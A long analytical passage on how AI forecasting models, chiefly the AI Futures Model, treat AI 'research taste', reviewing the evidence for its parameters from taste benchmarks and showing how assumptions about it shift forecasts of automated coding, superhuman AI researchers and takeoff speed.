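If a company trains its next AI system on ten times as many chips, with the same methods and without running any new experiments, the new system gets almost 1.8 times as much value from each experiment it chooses, according to the taste equation. If the company's AI systems instead run ten thousand experiments and study every result, but find nothing that improves the software, the equation leaves their taste unchanged, even though they have learned what doesn't work.

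In the online discussion of the model, a reader argued that coding tools already let researchers run many more experiments, so they get feedback sooner and should develop taste faster. The reader asked whether the model captured this or assumed that "taste improvement is only a function of effective compute, not of experiment throughput". In the equations, AI systems' taste does improve only with effective compute, while human taste does not improve at all, since its bell curve stays the same however many experiments researchers see. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the research organization behind the model, similarly objected to treating taste as "a generic competence". The authors do not seem to have published a reply to either comment.

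Lifland and Kokotajlo have written about related problems outside the taste equation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland notes that the model implicitly assumes progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms, and guesses that modeling data separately would delay the Automated Coder a bit. In December 2025, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and learning on the job as the two most plausible limitations of current AI systems, but suspected that a company could make up for poor data efficiency by learning from its whole fleet of deployed agents. If so, experience would accumulate much faster than it does for any one person. That could be an argument for a steep taste slope, but it depends on experience, and the slope has no term for the size of the fleet or for what its agents observe.

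The slope may nevertheless include some of the effect of experience. Lifland and colleagues estimated it from how quickly past AI systems moved through the human range on various measures. Newer systems also had more published research to learn from, so the slope reflects whatever they learned from it. The estimate would remain usable in a takeoff as long as the accumulation of experimental results kept pace with effective compute, but a fixed supply of chips might prevent that.

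## The data behind the taste parameters

The AI Futures Model requires three numbers for research taste: the spread of taste among people, the taste of the first Automated Coder (AC), and the taste slope. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, Lifland and colleagues say that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The taste parameters are closer to guesses. The spread is based on small opinion surveys, the AC's taste on almost no data, and the slope on AI systems' record on other skills. Researchers have since begun to test AI systems' taste directly, but their results conflict.

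### The spread among people

AI 2027 took its spread of 3.25 from eight people the forecasters knew. The later survey had twelve responses and also allows a comparison between the top researcher and the 90th-percentile researcher. In a population of 1,000, the top researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median and the 90th-percentile researcher about 1.3. On the model's bell curve, with a spread of 3.7, the 90th-percentile researcher should have 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the top researcher about 2.2 times the 90th-percentile researcher's.

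The model's reported ratio of 1.01 for this population means an almost perfect fit, but the reported 0.95 for a population of 100 is odd. The top researcher out of 100 is only 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so the same lead over the 90th percentile covers 1.0 standard deviation instead of 1.8. The same answers should therefore give a ratio of about 1.3. Unless the respondents answered separately for each population, at least one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

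Researchers may also be unable to judge the spread at all. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Researchers who can't agree on which of two proposals is better are unlikely to know how many times better the best researcher's choices are. The spread could still be large, since people with very different taste would also disagree, and a good researcher's advantage may show only over a long career.

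In August 2026, Lifland raised the spread to 4, partly because of early results from a direct test of taste. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and a third co-author uses 4.35. The three work together and have seen the same evidence, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the spread is about 4.

### Taste when coding is automated

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. To estimate how well an AC chooses experiments, Lifland and colleagues pick a time horizon and guess how well an AI with that horizon would choose them. Kokotajlo is uneasy about this step, and in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* prefers a guess that links taste to how much AI speeds up coding.

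The closest earlier estimate is in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, where Lifland and a co-author expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a frontier company. An AC has to meet a lower standard, so it could arrive earlier and with worse taste.

The starting level matters most for the period before the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). At the December 2025 medians, an AC with the taste of a median researcher needs about 200 times more effective compute to match the best human, but only about 36 times more if it starts one standard deviation higher.

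Recent evidence suggests that an AC's research taste would start high, at least for part of the skill. The best model in Sherburn's TasteVal designed experiments better than the expert baseline in October 2026, earlier than Lifland and colleagues expect an AC. But the benchmark uses a fixed research problem. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its own use of AI, lists choosing which problems matter and recognizing dead ends among the things people still do better. An AC could therefore be well above the median at designing experiments and below it at choosing what to study, but the takeoff model has only one number for both.

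### A slope borrowed from other skills

To estimate the slope, Lifland and colleagues looked at how quickly past AI systems moved through the human range on "a variety of metrics". The method requires a test many people have taken. A forecaster finds the share of those people that each successive AI system beats, converts the shares into standard deviations, and fits a line.

One commenter in an online discussion did this with a virology test that human experts had also taken. GPT-4 Turbo beat 43% of the experts and OpenAI's later model o3 beat 94%. On a bell curve, those scores are 0.18 standard deviations below the median and 1.55 above it. A line through six models rises by 0.90 standard deviations a year. The commenter dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November, and using the later date raises the slope to about 1.1. Either slope is around half of the takeoff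 model's 2.1, if that number is a gain per year of recent progress, as the model's arithmetic suggests.

Virology is one skill, and others would give different slopes. More seriously, the skills with this kind of data may not resemble taste. Most tests with human percentiles consist of short questions with known answers, and companies can train AI systems on huge numbers of similar questions. Researchers learn whether an experiment was worth running only after running it. If taste depends on such feedback, its growth is limited by the need to run experiments, which did not limit progress on exams.

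The method also favors skills that AI systems learned quickly, because a skill on which they have stalled below the human range has no crossing time to include in the average. The slope also depends on which people the AI systems are compared with. AI companies hire from a narrow group, so a standard deviation among their researchers is probably a smaller difference in ability than one among the general public. An AI system improving at a given rate would cross it sooner, so a slope measured against a broad population would be too low for comparisons with these researchers.

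Progress may not be linear in standard deviations, either. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers rank order as an alternative. On that measure, an AI system in a typical research field would be six tenfold steps in rank above the best human after six tenfold increases in effective compute. On a bell curve, each successive step in rank adds fewer standard deviations. Going from the best in 10 to the best in 100 adds 1.04, while going from the best in a million to the best in ten million adds only 0.45.

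That analysis describes rank order as too conservative near and above the top of the human range, and favors standard deviations. This is a judgment about abilities nobody has observed. The two scales are hard to tell apart among ordinary researchers, but they give very different results at 9.3 standard deviations, where the AI Futures Model places a superintelligent AI researcher.

### Tests scored by results

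Measuring taste directly would avoid these problems. In August 2026, a co-author of the AI Futures Model mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks whose results could be checked. The finished evaluation appears to be Sherburn's TasteVal, published that October. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) links to a P-Zero post with the same findings.

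Sherburn used eight new, open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The best expert attempt at each problem served as the baseline. On average, the best of two to four people is between half and one standard deviation above the middle of the group, so the baseline represents a good researcher if the recruits resemble the staff of AI companies. A run ended after using 40 hours on an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, or after 120 hours overall. The best model, Opus 5.5, cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

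The benchmark covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, so it directly measures how fast taste grows. Until December 2025, the frontier models' taste doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The table below converts these trends into standard deviations a year, using the forecasting model's bell curve with a spread of 3.7. The last column allows for that model's diminishing returns to experiment compute.

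| Source of the slope | Standard deviations per year | With diminishing returns to compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 median | 2.1 | |
| Virology test | 0.9 to 1.1 | |
| Sherburn, 2023 to December 2025 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Sherburn, since December 2025 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The model's median is above the older trend and far below the newer one. Even a doubling every five months, the slow end of the confidence interval, gives 2.6 standard deviations a year after the adjustment for compute.

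Putting 4.3 or 6.6 straight into a forecast would be a mistake, though. When Sherburn measured the models by their final scores instead of the compute they saved, scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no break in the trend. A small lead in score can mean a large saving in compute when more experiments bring little improvement. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 20 hours of computing and 85 after 40, while an AI system scores 85 after 20 hours and 90 after 40. The AI's final score is only 6% higher, but it needed half the compute to match the expert, so it has twice the taste.

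Both measures are legitimate, but the one based on compute is closer to what forecasters mean by taste. Its growth depends partly on how flat the expert's curve is near the end of a run, which could differ on longer projects. If taste were a fixed power of general capability, it should have accelerated about as much as capability did. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. On the compute measure, taste accelerated almost fivefold. Task length is a crude measure of capability, but the mismatch suggests that either the relationship between taste and capability changed or the benchmark exaggerates the recent gains.

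This is a test of taste because compute is kept equal. Anthropic describes a more dramatic result from AI agents that studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, but they used 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. Their advantage may come partly from better choices and partly from more attempts. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

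An older study shows that a research proposal can impress experts for reasons that have little to do with whether it works, so an idea's results matter more than its reception. Expert reviewers had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, each spending more than 100 hours and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, which erased the AI lead. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

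### Tests scored by opinion

Many research decisions have no quick result to score, so some tests rely on a judge. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, between January and March 2026, in which the researcher's chosen direction led the work off course. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then chose between the model's proposal and what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

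The 64% comes from moments when people had chosen badly, so it does not mean that Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. The company ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the AI proposals won about 20% of the time. Assuming that rate for Mythos Preview, the model would win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions were weak. The increase from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. However, the slope requires value per experiment, and there is no conversion from win rate to that measure.

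*TASTE* relies on human judges instead. Baig and colleagues took 93 proposals presented in an Anthropic research fellowship and used Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated the proposals. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored these new proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each set, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

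The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and the scores differ by at least two points. These criteria, along with a limit on how often any proposal can appear, left 92 pairs. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared the preferences in these pairs with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

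The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, each with a confidence interval of about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5's agreement was only 48% at its lowest effort setting, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats the researchers tried.

Part of the gap between the AI models and the human researchers seems to come more from the models' habit of following prompts too closely than from bad taste. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions and 60% overall, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave the question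 a lot of weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs improved by 17 points across the models.

The 77% is also a generous standard, because it comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and it was filtered for confidence. Without the discussion and the filter, agreement was close to chance. In the online discussion of the paper, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to compare AI models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The time limits also allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. That may be enough to notice a confused plan, but it is hardly enough to decide whether a subtle one is worth months of work.

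### Tests scored by the published record

Published papers are an easier source of data, since they already exist in large numbers. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, used how quickly papers collect citations. It started from 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all from early 2024, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms. It removed the results from these papers, had AI models choose between pairs of the ideas, and compared the resulting ranking with the papers' citations per month over their first 15 months. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, however the question was phrased.

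No human researchers took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Its creators concluded only that these models did not have superhuman taste, and they suspected that citations were a flawed measure. An idea may collect citations because it is easy to reuse, because its authors are famous, or because it came out a month before its rivals, and none of these makes it a better use of a company's computing power.

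In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched the work that the research communities in those areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the literature they cited and in the ideas they proposed. But the test counts a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 as a miss, even if it was better than the ones people did pursue.

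In a smaller experiment, posted online in 2026, seven models guessed the hidden follow-up experiments of four AI safety papers. Scores varied more between papers than between models. With 64 guesses each, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did as well as or better than Fable 5 on all four papers. This is weak evidence, because there were so few papers and a good plan can differ from the published one. Still, if taste simply followed general capability, one would expect Fable 5, the stronger model, to do better.

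### Different targets, different rankings

These scores can't be compared on a single scale. Opus 5 matched human experts in P-Zero's preliminary results but scored near chance in the test by Baig and colleagues. Measurement error may account for some of the difference, but the tasks have little in common. In Sherburn's TasteVal, the AI system sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can recover from a bad first idea, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge a complete plan without running any experiments.

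*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is picking a problem, from tactical taste, which is finding a way to solve it. Hall and Myers found a gap between the two in political economy. Their test, SnyderBench, compares AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Similarly, the strongest results within AI research come from tests that supply the problem.

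Forecasts need to know the value gained per experiment, so measured results are the best target for a test of taste. Agreement with experts is a limited target because an AI system with much better taste than the judges would often disagree with them and lose points for it. Such a test can't detect the superhuman taste that fast takeoffs require. Citations and later publications have the same limit, since they record what people chose to work on. But measured results are available only for problems with a clear score and a short wait. A company deciding whether to spend a year on a new training method has neither, and taste may be most valuable in such decisions.

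Whether the tests support the idea that taste improves with general capability also depends on what they score taste against. When the target is measured results, newer models are clearly better, as the AI Futures Model assumes. When the target is agreement with safety researchers, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general tasks. A forecaster could therefore conclude that taste rises steeply with capability or hardly at all, depending on which kind of test they used. The steep slope is better supported for designing experiments on a given problem, but there is no good reason yet to apply it to choosing problems.

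### What successive models cannot show

Suppose that the tests agreed and that everyone accepted a slope of 2.1 standard deviations a year. That number would describe how taste rises from one release to the next, without identifying the cause, because newer AI systems have both more effective compute and more past research to learn from. Writing K for the experience stock, the accumulated and still relevant lessons of past experiments, a simple account of taste with both causes is:

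z = a × log(E) + b × log(K) + constant

Here z is again the AI system's distance above the human median, a is the effect of capability when experience stays the same, and b is the effect of experience when capability stays the same. If log(K) has risen by k for every unit of log(E), the slope that a forecaster measures against effective compute is:

measured slope = a + b × k

Many combinations of a and b give the same slope. Capability might account for all 2.1 standard deviations, or for 0.6 of them, with experience accounting for the other 1.5. Testing more models more precisely would reduce the uncertainty about the total, but it wouldn't show how much comes from each as long as effective compute and experience continued to rise together. The AI Futures Model in effect assigns the whole slope to a. If experimental results stopped keeping pace with effective compute, k would drop, and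 so would the slope unless b were zero.

New, unpublished test problems don't get around this either. Sherburn keeps the benchmark's tasks secret so that companies can't train on them, which prevents an AI system from memorizing the answers. But a newer system may still have learned from thousands of related experiments, and a good test of taste should reward that kind of learning.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that AI systems fail at for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also allows that scaling up compute and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% in its comparison of next steps is what we would expect if taste is such a capability, but we would equally expect it if the newer model had simply trained on more records of how research projects turn out.

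Separating the two causes requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Baig and colleagues did something like this by giving AI models examples of the researchers' preferences before testing them, which added information without changing the underlying models. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. The models had learned something about the judges, whereas taste gained from experience would have to come from the outcomes of experiments.

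## How far the forecasts move when the taste assumptions change

The published evidence is consistent with a taste slope anywhere from about one standard deviation a year to more than four. Across that range, the date of the Automated Coder (AC) hardly moves, and the date of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) moves by about a year. The time from SAR to superintelligence can range from months to decades if the company gets no new chips.

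### The December 2025 simulations

Lifland and colleagues ran the AI Futures Model many times, each time drawing every parameter at random from a range they considered plausible. With Lifland's ranges, 38% of the runs had a taste-only singularity. In 17% of the runs, each doubling of research speed took less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

A taste-only singularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. Superintelligence (ASI) followed AC within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. If all these percentages describe the same set of runs, at least 12% of runs had a taste-only singularity but took more than a year to get from AC to ASI, and at least 5% reached ASI within three years without one. Takeoff was as fast as AI 2027's median in 38% of runs (by coincidence, the same share that had a taste-only singularity).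 That is more than twice the share with doublings as aggressive as AI 2027's, because the company in the model keeps adding chips.

The median model run took five years to get from AC to ASI, but Lifland's own median forecast was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI systems could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Another reason was that a company with vast amounts of AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Neither reason involves taste, so Lifland's two-year median is poor evidence for a steep taste slope.

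In the simulations, earlier takeoffs also tend to be faster. Among runs that reached AI 2027's superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings more aggressive than AI 2027's. Lifland and colleagues partly built this link in by assuming that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was right, because if full automation comes late, companies will have accumulated enormous computing power by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

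### Why the slope matters so much

In a summary of the model, Kwa described the time from AC to ASI as very sensitive to the taste slope. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 6.2 standard deviations above the best human, so the slope determines how much general progress a company needs to get there. It also determines how much faster research goes along the way. The taste spread affects only the speed of research, because the model defines its milestones in standard deviations.

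*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the model, describes the slope as standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as the original model's arithmetic suggested. Going from SAR to SIAR takes about three years' worth of progress at that pace with Lifland's December slope of 2.1, and about two with a slope of 3.

Several other parameters can stretch the time from AC to ASI beyond six and a half years. Two of them, the taste spread and the AC's starting taste, also concern research taste. The rest do not:

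- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow research
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor
- how far beyond SAR an AI system must get before it matches top experts in virtually every field, a milestone the authors call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI)

Lifland and colleagues are very unsure about unlimited coding labor. Their 90% interval for the resulting speedup runs from 2 to 201 times.

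The length of takeoff also depends on when it starts. One reader noticed that a parameter meant for forecasting AC also lengthened takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. One author suspected that it did this only by delaying AC, and tested the idea by using two different parameters to delay AC to about January 2040. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times, about a year and a half longer than the original 2.7 years, with no change to the taste parameters. In the model, companies are adding chips more slowly by 2040, so new compute speeds up a later takeoff less.

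### Three forecasters around the threshold

In the August 2026 revision, Lifland raised both the taste slope and the taste spread after seeing P-Zero's early results. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, chose even higher values, and Kokotajlo kept his slope, which was already the steepest of the three.

The table below shows what these choices imply. The ratio b, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before, depends on the taste elasticity m and the difficulty exponent β. The calculation scales m in proportion to the slope and the logarithm of the spread, and keeps β at 0.315, Lifland's December median, for all three forecasters. The last column also assumes that the company has no new chips and that it is making four years' worth of progress per calendar year when SAR arrives.

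| Settings | Taste slope | Taste spread | m | b | SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.248 | 1.21 | 13 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.288 | 1.07 | 9 months |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.357 | 0.92 | 6 months |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.89 | 5 months |

The last three columns illustrate the effect of the taste settings alone. They are not outputs of the full model, and any of the three forecasters might disagree with the value of β.

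On these numbers, better taste alone makes progress accelerate in Halstead's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but not quite in Lifland's. The difference is less dramatic than the word "singularity" suggests, because nothing changes abruptly when b falls below the threshold of 1. Research taste has to double only about four times between SAR and SIAR, so a small difference in b has little time to compound. The slope itself is therefore a better guide to the length of takeoff than whether a forecaster expects a taste-only singularity.

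The three forecasters also disagree much less than the evidence would allow. With a spread of 3.7, the last column would be roughly 27 years if the slope were 1, which is about what the virology test gave. It would be under three months if the slope were 4.3, the value from Sherburn's recent results after adjusting for diminishing returns to compute. No company would go 27 years without new chips, but the comparison shows how much takeoff would depend on hardware if the slope were shallow.

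The difficulty exponent β matters about as much. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which uses the same equation for software progress, Kwa lets β range from 0.3 to 1. The value of 0.315 is near the bottom of that range. If β were 0.5, b would be above 1 for all three forecasters (1.67 for Lifland, 1.32 for Halstead and 1.26 for Kokotajlo). Going from SAR to SIAR would then take 27 months with Lifland's taste settings and 10 with Kokotajlo's. A moderate change in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore affect the forecast more than the three forecasters' entire disagreement about taste.

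### The wait for a new training run

The training delay that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added to the model matters most in the fastest takeoffs.

Suppose a training run takes three months. Until it finishes, the company's research depends on the previous system's taste, while the easy improvements get used up. Progress slows a little during each run and picks up when the new system takes over. If taste would otherwise double about once a year, a three-month wait has little effect. But if taste would double in six weeks and then again in three weeks under the equations without a delay, the company would accumulate several doublings' worth of better methods before any AI system could use them.

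Writing τ for the delay, the growth rate at time t becomes:

growth rate of S(t) ∝ S(t − τ)^m / S(t)^β

The numerator contains the software that existed when the current system's training began. Without a delay, infinitely many doublings can occur in a finite time if m is above β. A fixed delay, however short, prevents this, because the AI researchers' taste stays finite during each training run and only the next run can raise it. A company could shorten its runs, but it would then train each system with less compute, which in this model means worse taste.

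Halstead suspects that the model still omits some steps that have to happen one after another, noting that the authors overlooked one such step, retraining, until recently. To allow for such steps, Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. Halstead also capped many of the simulations at ten, five or two years, since the model ignores AI's effect on chip production. Both adjustments limit how much the taste slope can change the result, because takeoffs with a very high slope can reach the minimum and those with a very low slope often reach the cap.

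### Where other models put taste

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any parameter's value. Several well-known models have no variable for research taste, so their assumptions about it are built into other quantities.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide AI research into many tasks. A forecaster estimates how much more effective compute an AI system needs to do all the tasks than to do the easiest 20%. If choosing experiments is one of the hardest tasks, as most accounts of research suggest, then some of that extra compute is needed for taste, and a forecaster who thinks taste is hard to acquire should raise the estimate.

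Modeling AI progress as the automation of tasks works reasonably well up to the level of human researchers. But the Full Takeoff Model and GATE treat each task as either automated or not, so they have no direct way to represent an AI system that chooses experiments several times better than the best human, and can only count it as more labor. Lifland and colleagues note that neither model's developers claim it handles the period after full automation well. Both models mainly forecast the date of human-level AI. The Full Takeoff Model originally gave 2040, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. GATE's median settings give 2034.

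*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, covers the period after full automation. Its model holds experiment compute constant and makes the amount of research labor proportional to the level of AI software. It treats every improvement in AI, including better judgement about experiments, as equivalent to adding researchers working in parallel.

Lifland and colleagues find parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste. A thousand extra researchers who share the same chips mostly wait for one another, whereas one researcher with better ideas can improve the use of every chip. Converting between the two therefore depends on how many ordinary researchers it would take to equal a given improvement in taste, which is hard to estimate. If the number is large, small improvements in AI systems are worth a lot of labor and progress is more likely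 to accelerate, but the model has no separate setting for it.

Forethought, which published the model, estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. These estimates draw partly on surveys and on lists of what the AI systems could do better, so they can include any initial advantage in taste. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% probability that progress would accelerate from there. That figure covers acceleration from all research labor, whereas the 38% in the AI Futures Model covers only acceleration from better taste, so the two need not conflict. Overall, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

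**Automation.** Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters and makes no claim about what happens after SAR. In its notation, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems have automated, L is human labor and C is compute:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

People do only the tasks that AI systems cannot, so each remaining task gets more human attention as f rises. At 99% automation, each remaining task has a hundred times as many people working on it as with no automation. The exponent α limits how much this raises research output. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so going from no automation to 99% multiplies output by only about 2.6. Growing compute contributes more.

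According to the AI Futures Model, a company whose AI systems all had research taste as good as the best human's would improve research by a factor of about 3.4 over an all-human staff. That is more than Kwa's model for METR gives for automating 99% of research. The two numbers partly measure the same effect, because Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning involved in coding. Kwa deliberately leaves out taste beyond that point, and says takeoff could be faster than the METR model predicts if superhuman taste turned out to make research far more efficient.

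The omission seems to matter much less for the date of near-full automation. METR's headline median for more than 99% automation is late 2032, although the note's list of findings gives mid-2032. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Making automation harder pushes the median past 2036 only if AI software has to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. Kwa finds that AI software would be at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035 even without automated taste or full automation.

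### The dates of AC and SAR

Forecasts of AC have changed quite a lot, but not because of research taste. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and gave reasons related to coding: newer data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, a faster trend in that length, and the quality of recent coding agents.

By August, the three forecasters' medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The authors also tried a formula with no taste in it. Kokotajlo estimated that AI systems made coders twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AC would arrive when coders were 20 times as fast. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The result is May 2028, only six months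 after Kokotajlo's overall median. In the full model, taste can make AC arrive earlier by speeding up research, but an AI system with a median researcher's taste improves the company's average by only about 12%.

SAR is different because its definition includes taste. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, put a 50% chance on SAR arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed AI development. The main reason was a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold.

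They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways, only some of which use research taste.

| Method | Uses research taste? | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | Yes | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | Yes | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speedup per point of capability | No | July or December 2027 |
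| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | No | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | No | Mid-2028 |

The methods with a taste variable give somewhat earlier dates, but all five dates fall within about a year and a half of each other. The methods are hardly independent, since the same team applied them and several rely on information about a single company. Still, the results suggest that someone who doesn't believe in a separate taste variable could reach a fairly similar date.

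A poor estimate of the taste slope can't move the date very far here, because the distance to the best human is short and the assumed pace is fast. In the median run that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI systems already had a median researcher's taste in September 2026 and needed another 3.1 standard deviations to match the best human. At twice the historical pace, that takes about six months with Kokotajlo's slope, eight months with Lifland's, and about a year and a half even with a slope of 1.

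The assumed pace is the weaker part of the argument. With Kokotajlo's August settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November, and the authors could not determine which part of the model was wrong. Keeping only the runs that fit the new estimate could also bias the forecast. If something other than AI caused some of the acceleration, those runs will tend to give AI systems too much taste, because high taste is one way for a run to reproduce the full speedup. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in experiment compute is a likely cause. The authors' own check supports this concern, since the forecast became slower when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

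### Progress after SAR

The November forecast also gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, depending on the author. This would require taste to keep improving quickly beyond the human range, and better AI research to produce AI systems that are better at everything else. Tadepalli objects that METR's report contains no evidence for the second requirement. Many people who expect a slow takeoff already accept that AI research will be automated, so faster AI research should not change their minds. They think AI systems will then need data from other fields, which research inside an AI company can't provide.

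ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* explores a related possibility by dividing research taste into two skills. A company tests ideas at small scale and then runs the best one at large scale. One skill, called transfer, is choosing ideas whose benefits survive the larger run. The other, called validity, is choosing ideas that improve what the company really cares about, instead of merely raising the score it measures. A failed transfer shows up when the large run finishes. Poor validity may remain hidden until people use the system for real work, so it is harder to train an AI system to avoid it.

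If validity and transfer both improve by 3 standard deviations per year of progress, as in Kokotajlo's settings, the adapted model predicts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the original model's median of July 2027. When ronbodkin slows the improvement in validity to 0.5 standard deviations and leaves transfer at 3, the date becomes February 2029.

A sixfold cut in the growth of one part of taste delays TED-AI by twenty months. The delay would presumably be longer if compute were not growing by about 180% a year in the model and transfer were not improving. No measurement supports the assumed slope of 0.5, but treating this part of taste separately is plausible and fits test results showing that AI systems do best when someone else has supplied the problem and the score. A single slope estimated from such tests would be too optimistic about the skill that nobody has managed to score.

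Dividing taste this way makes its growth more realistic but doesn't change what drives it. In ronbodkin's model, both skills improve with each year's worth of general AI progress, as taste does in the original. An AI system could therefore get better at validity without seeing more real-world results, even though the need for those results is supposed to make validity hard to learn.

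## Research taste as a stock built up by experiments

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut has proposed that research taste depends mainly on what AI systems have learned from experiments. None of the forecasting models covered so far has a variable for this. Sourbut wrote two of the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that raised this problem, the one describing research as exploration and the one objecting to treating taste as "a generic competence". Earlier in 2025, Sourbut had debated the question with Tom Davidson in the comments under Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* They disagreed more about how large the effects are than about how taste works.

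### How taste accumulates and goes out of date

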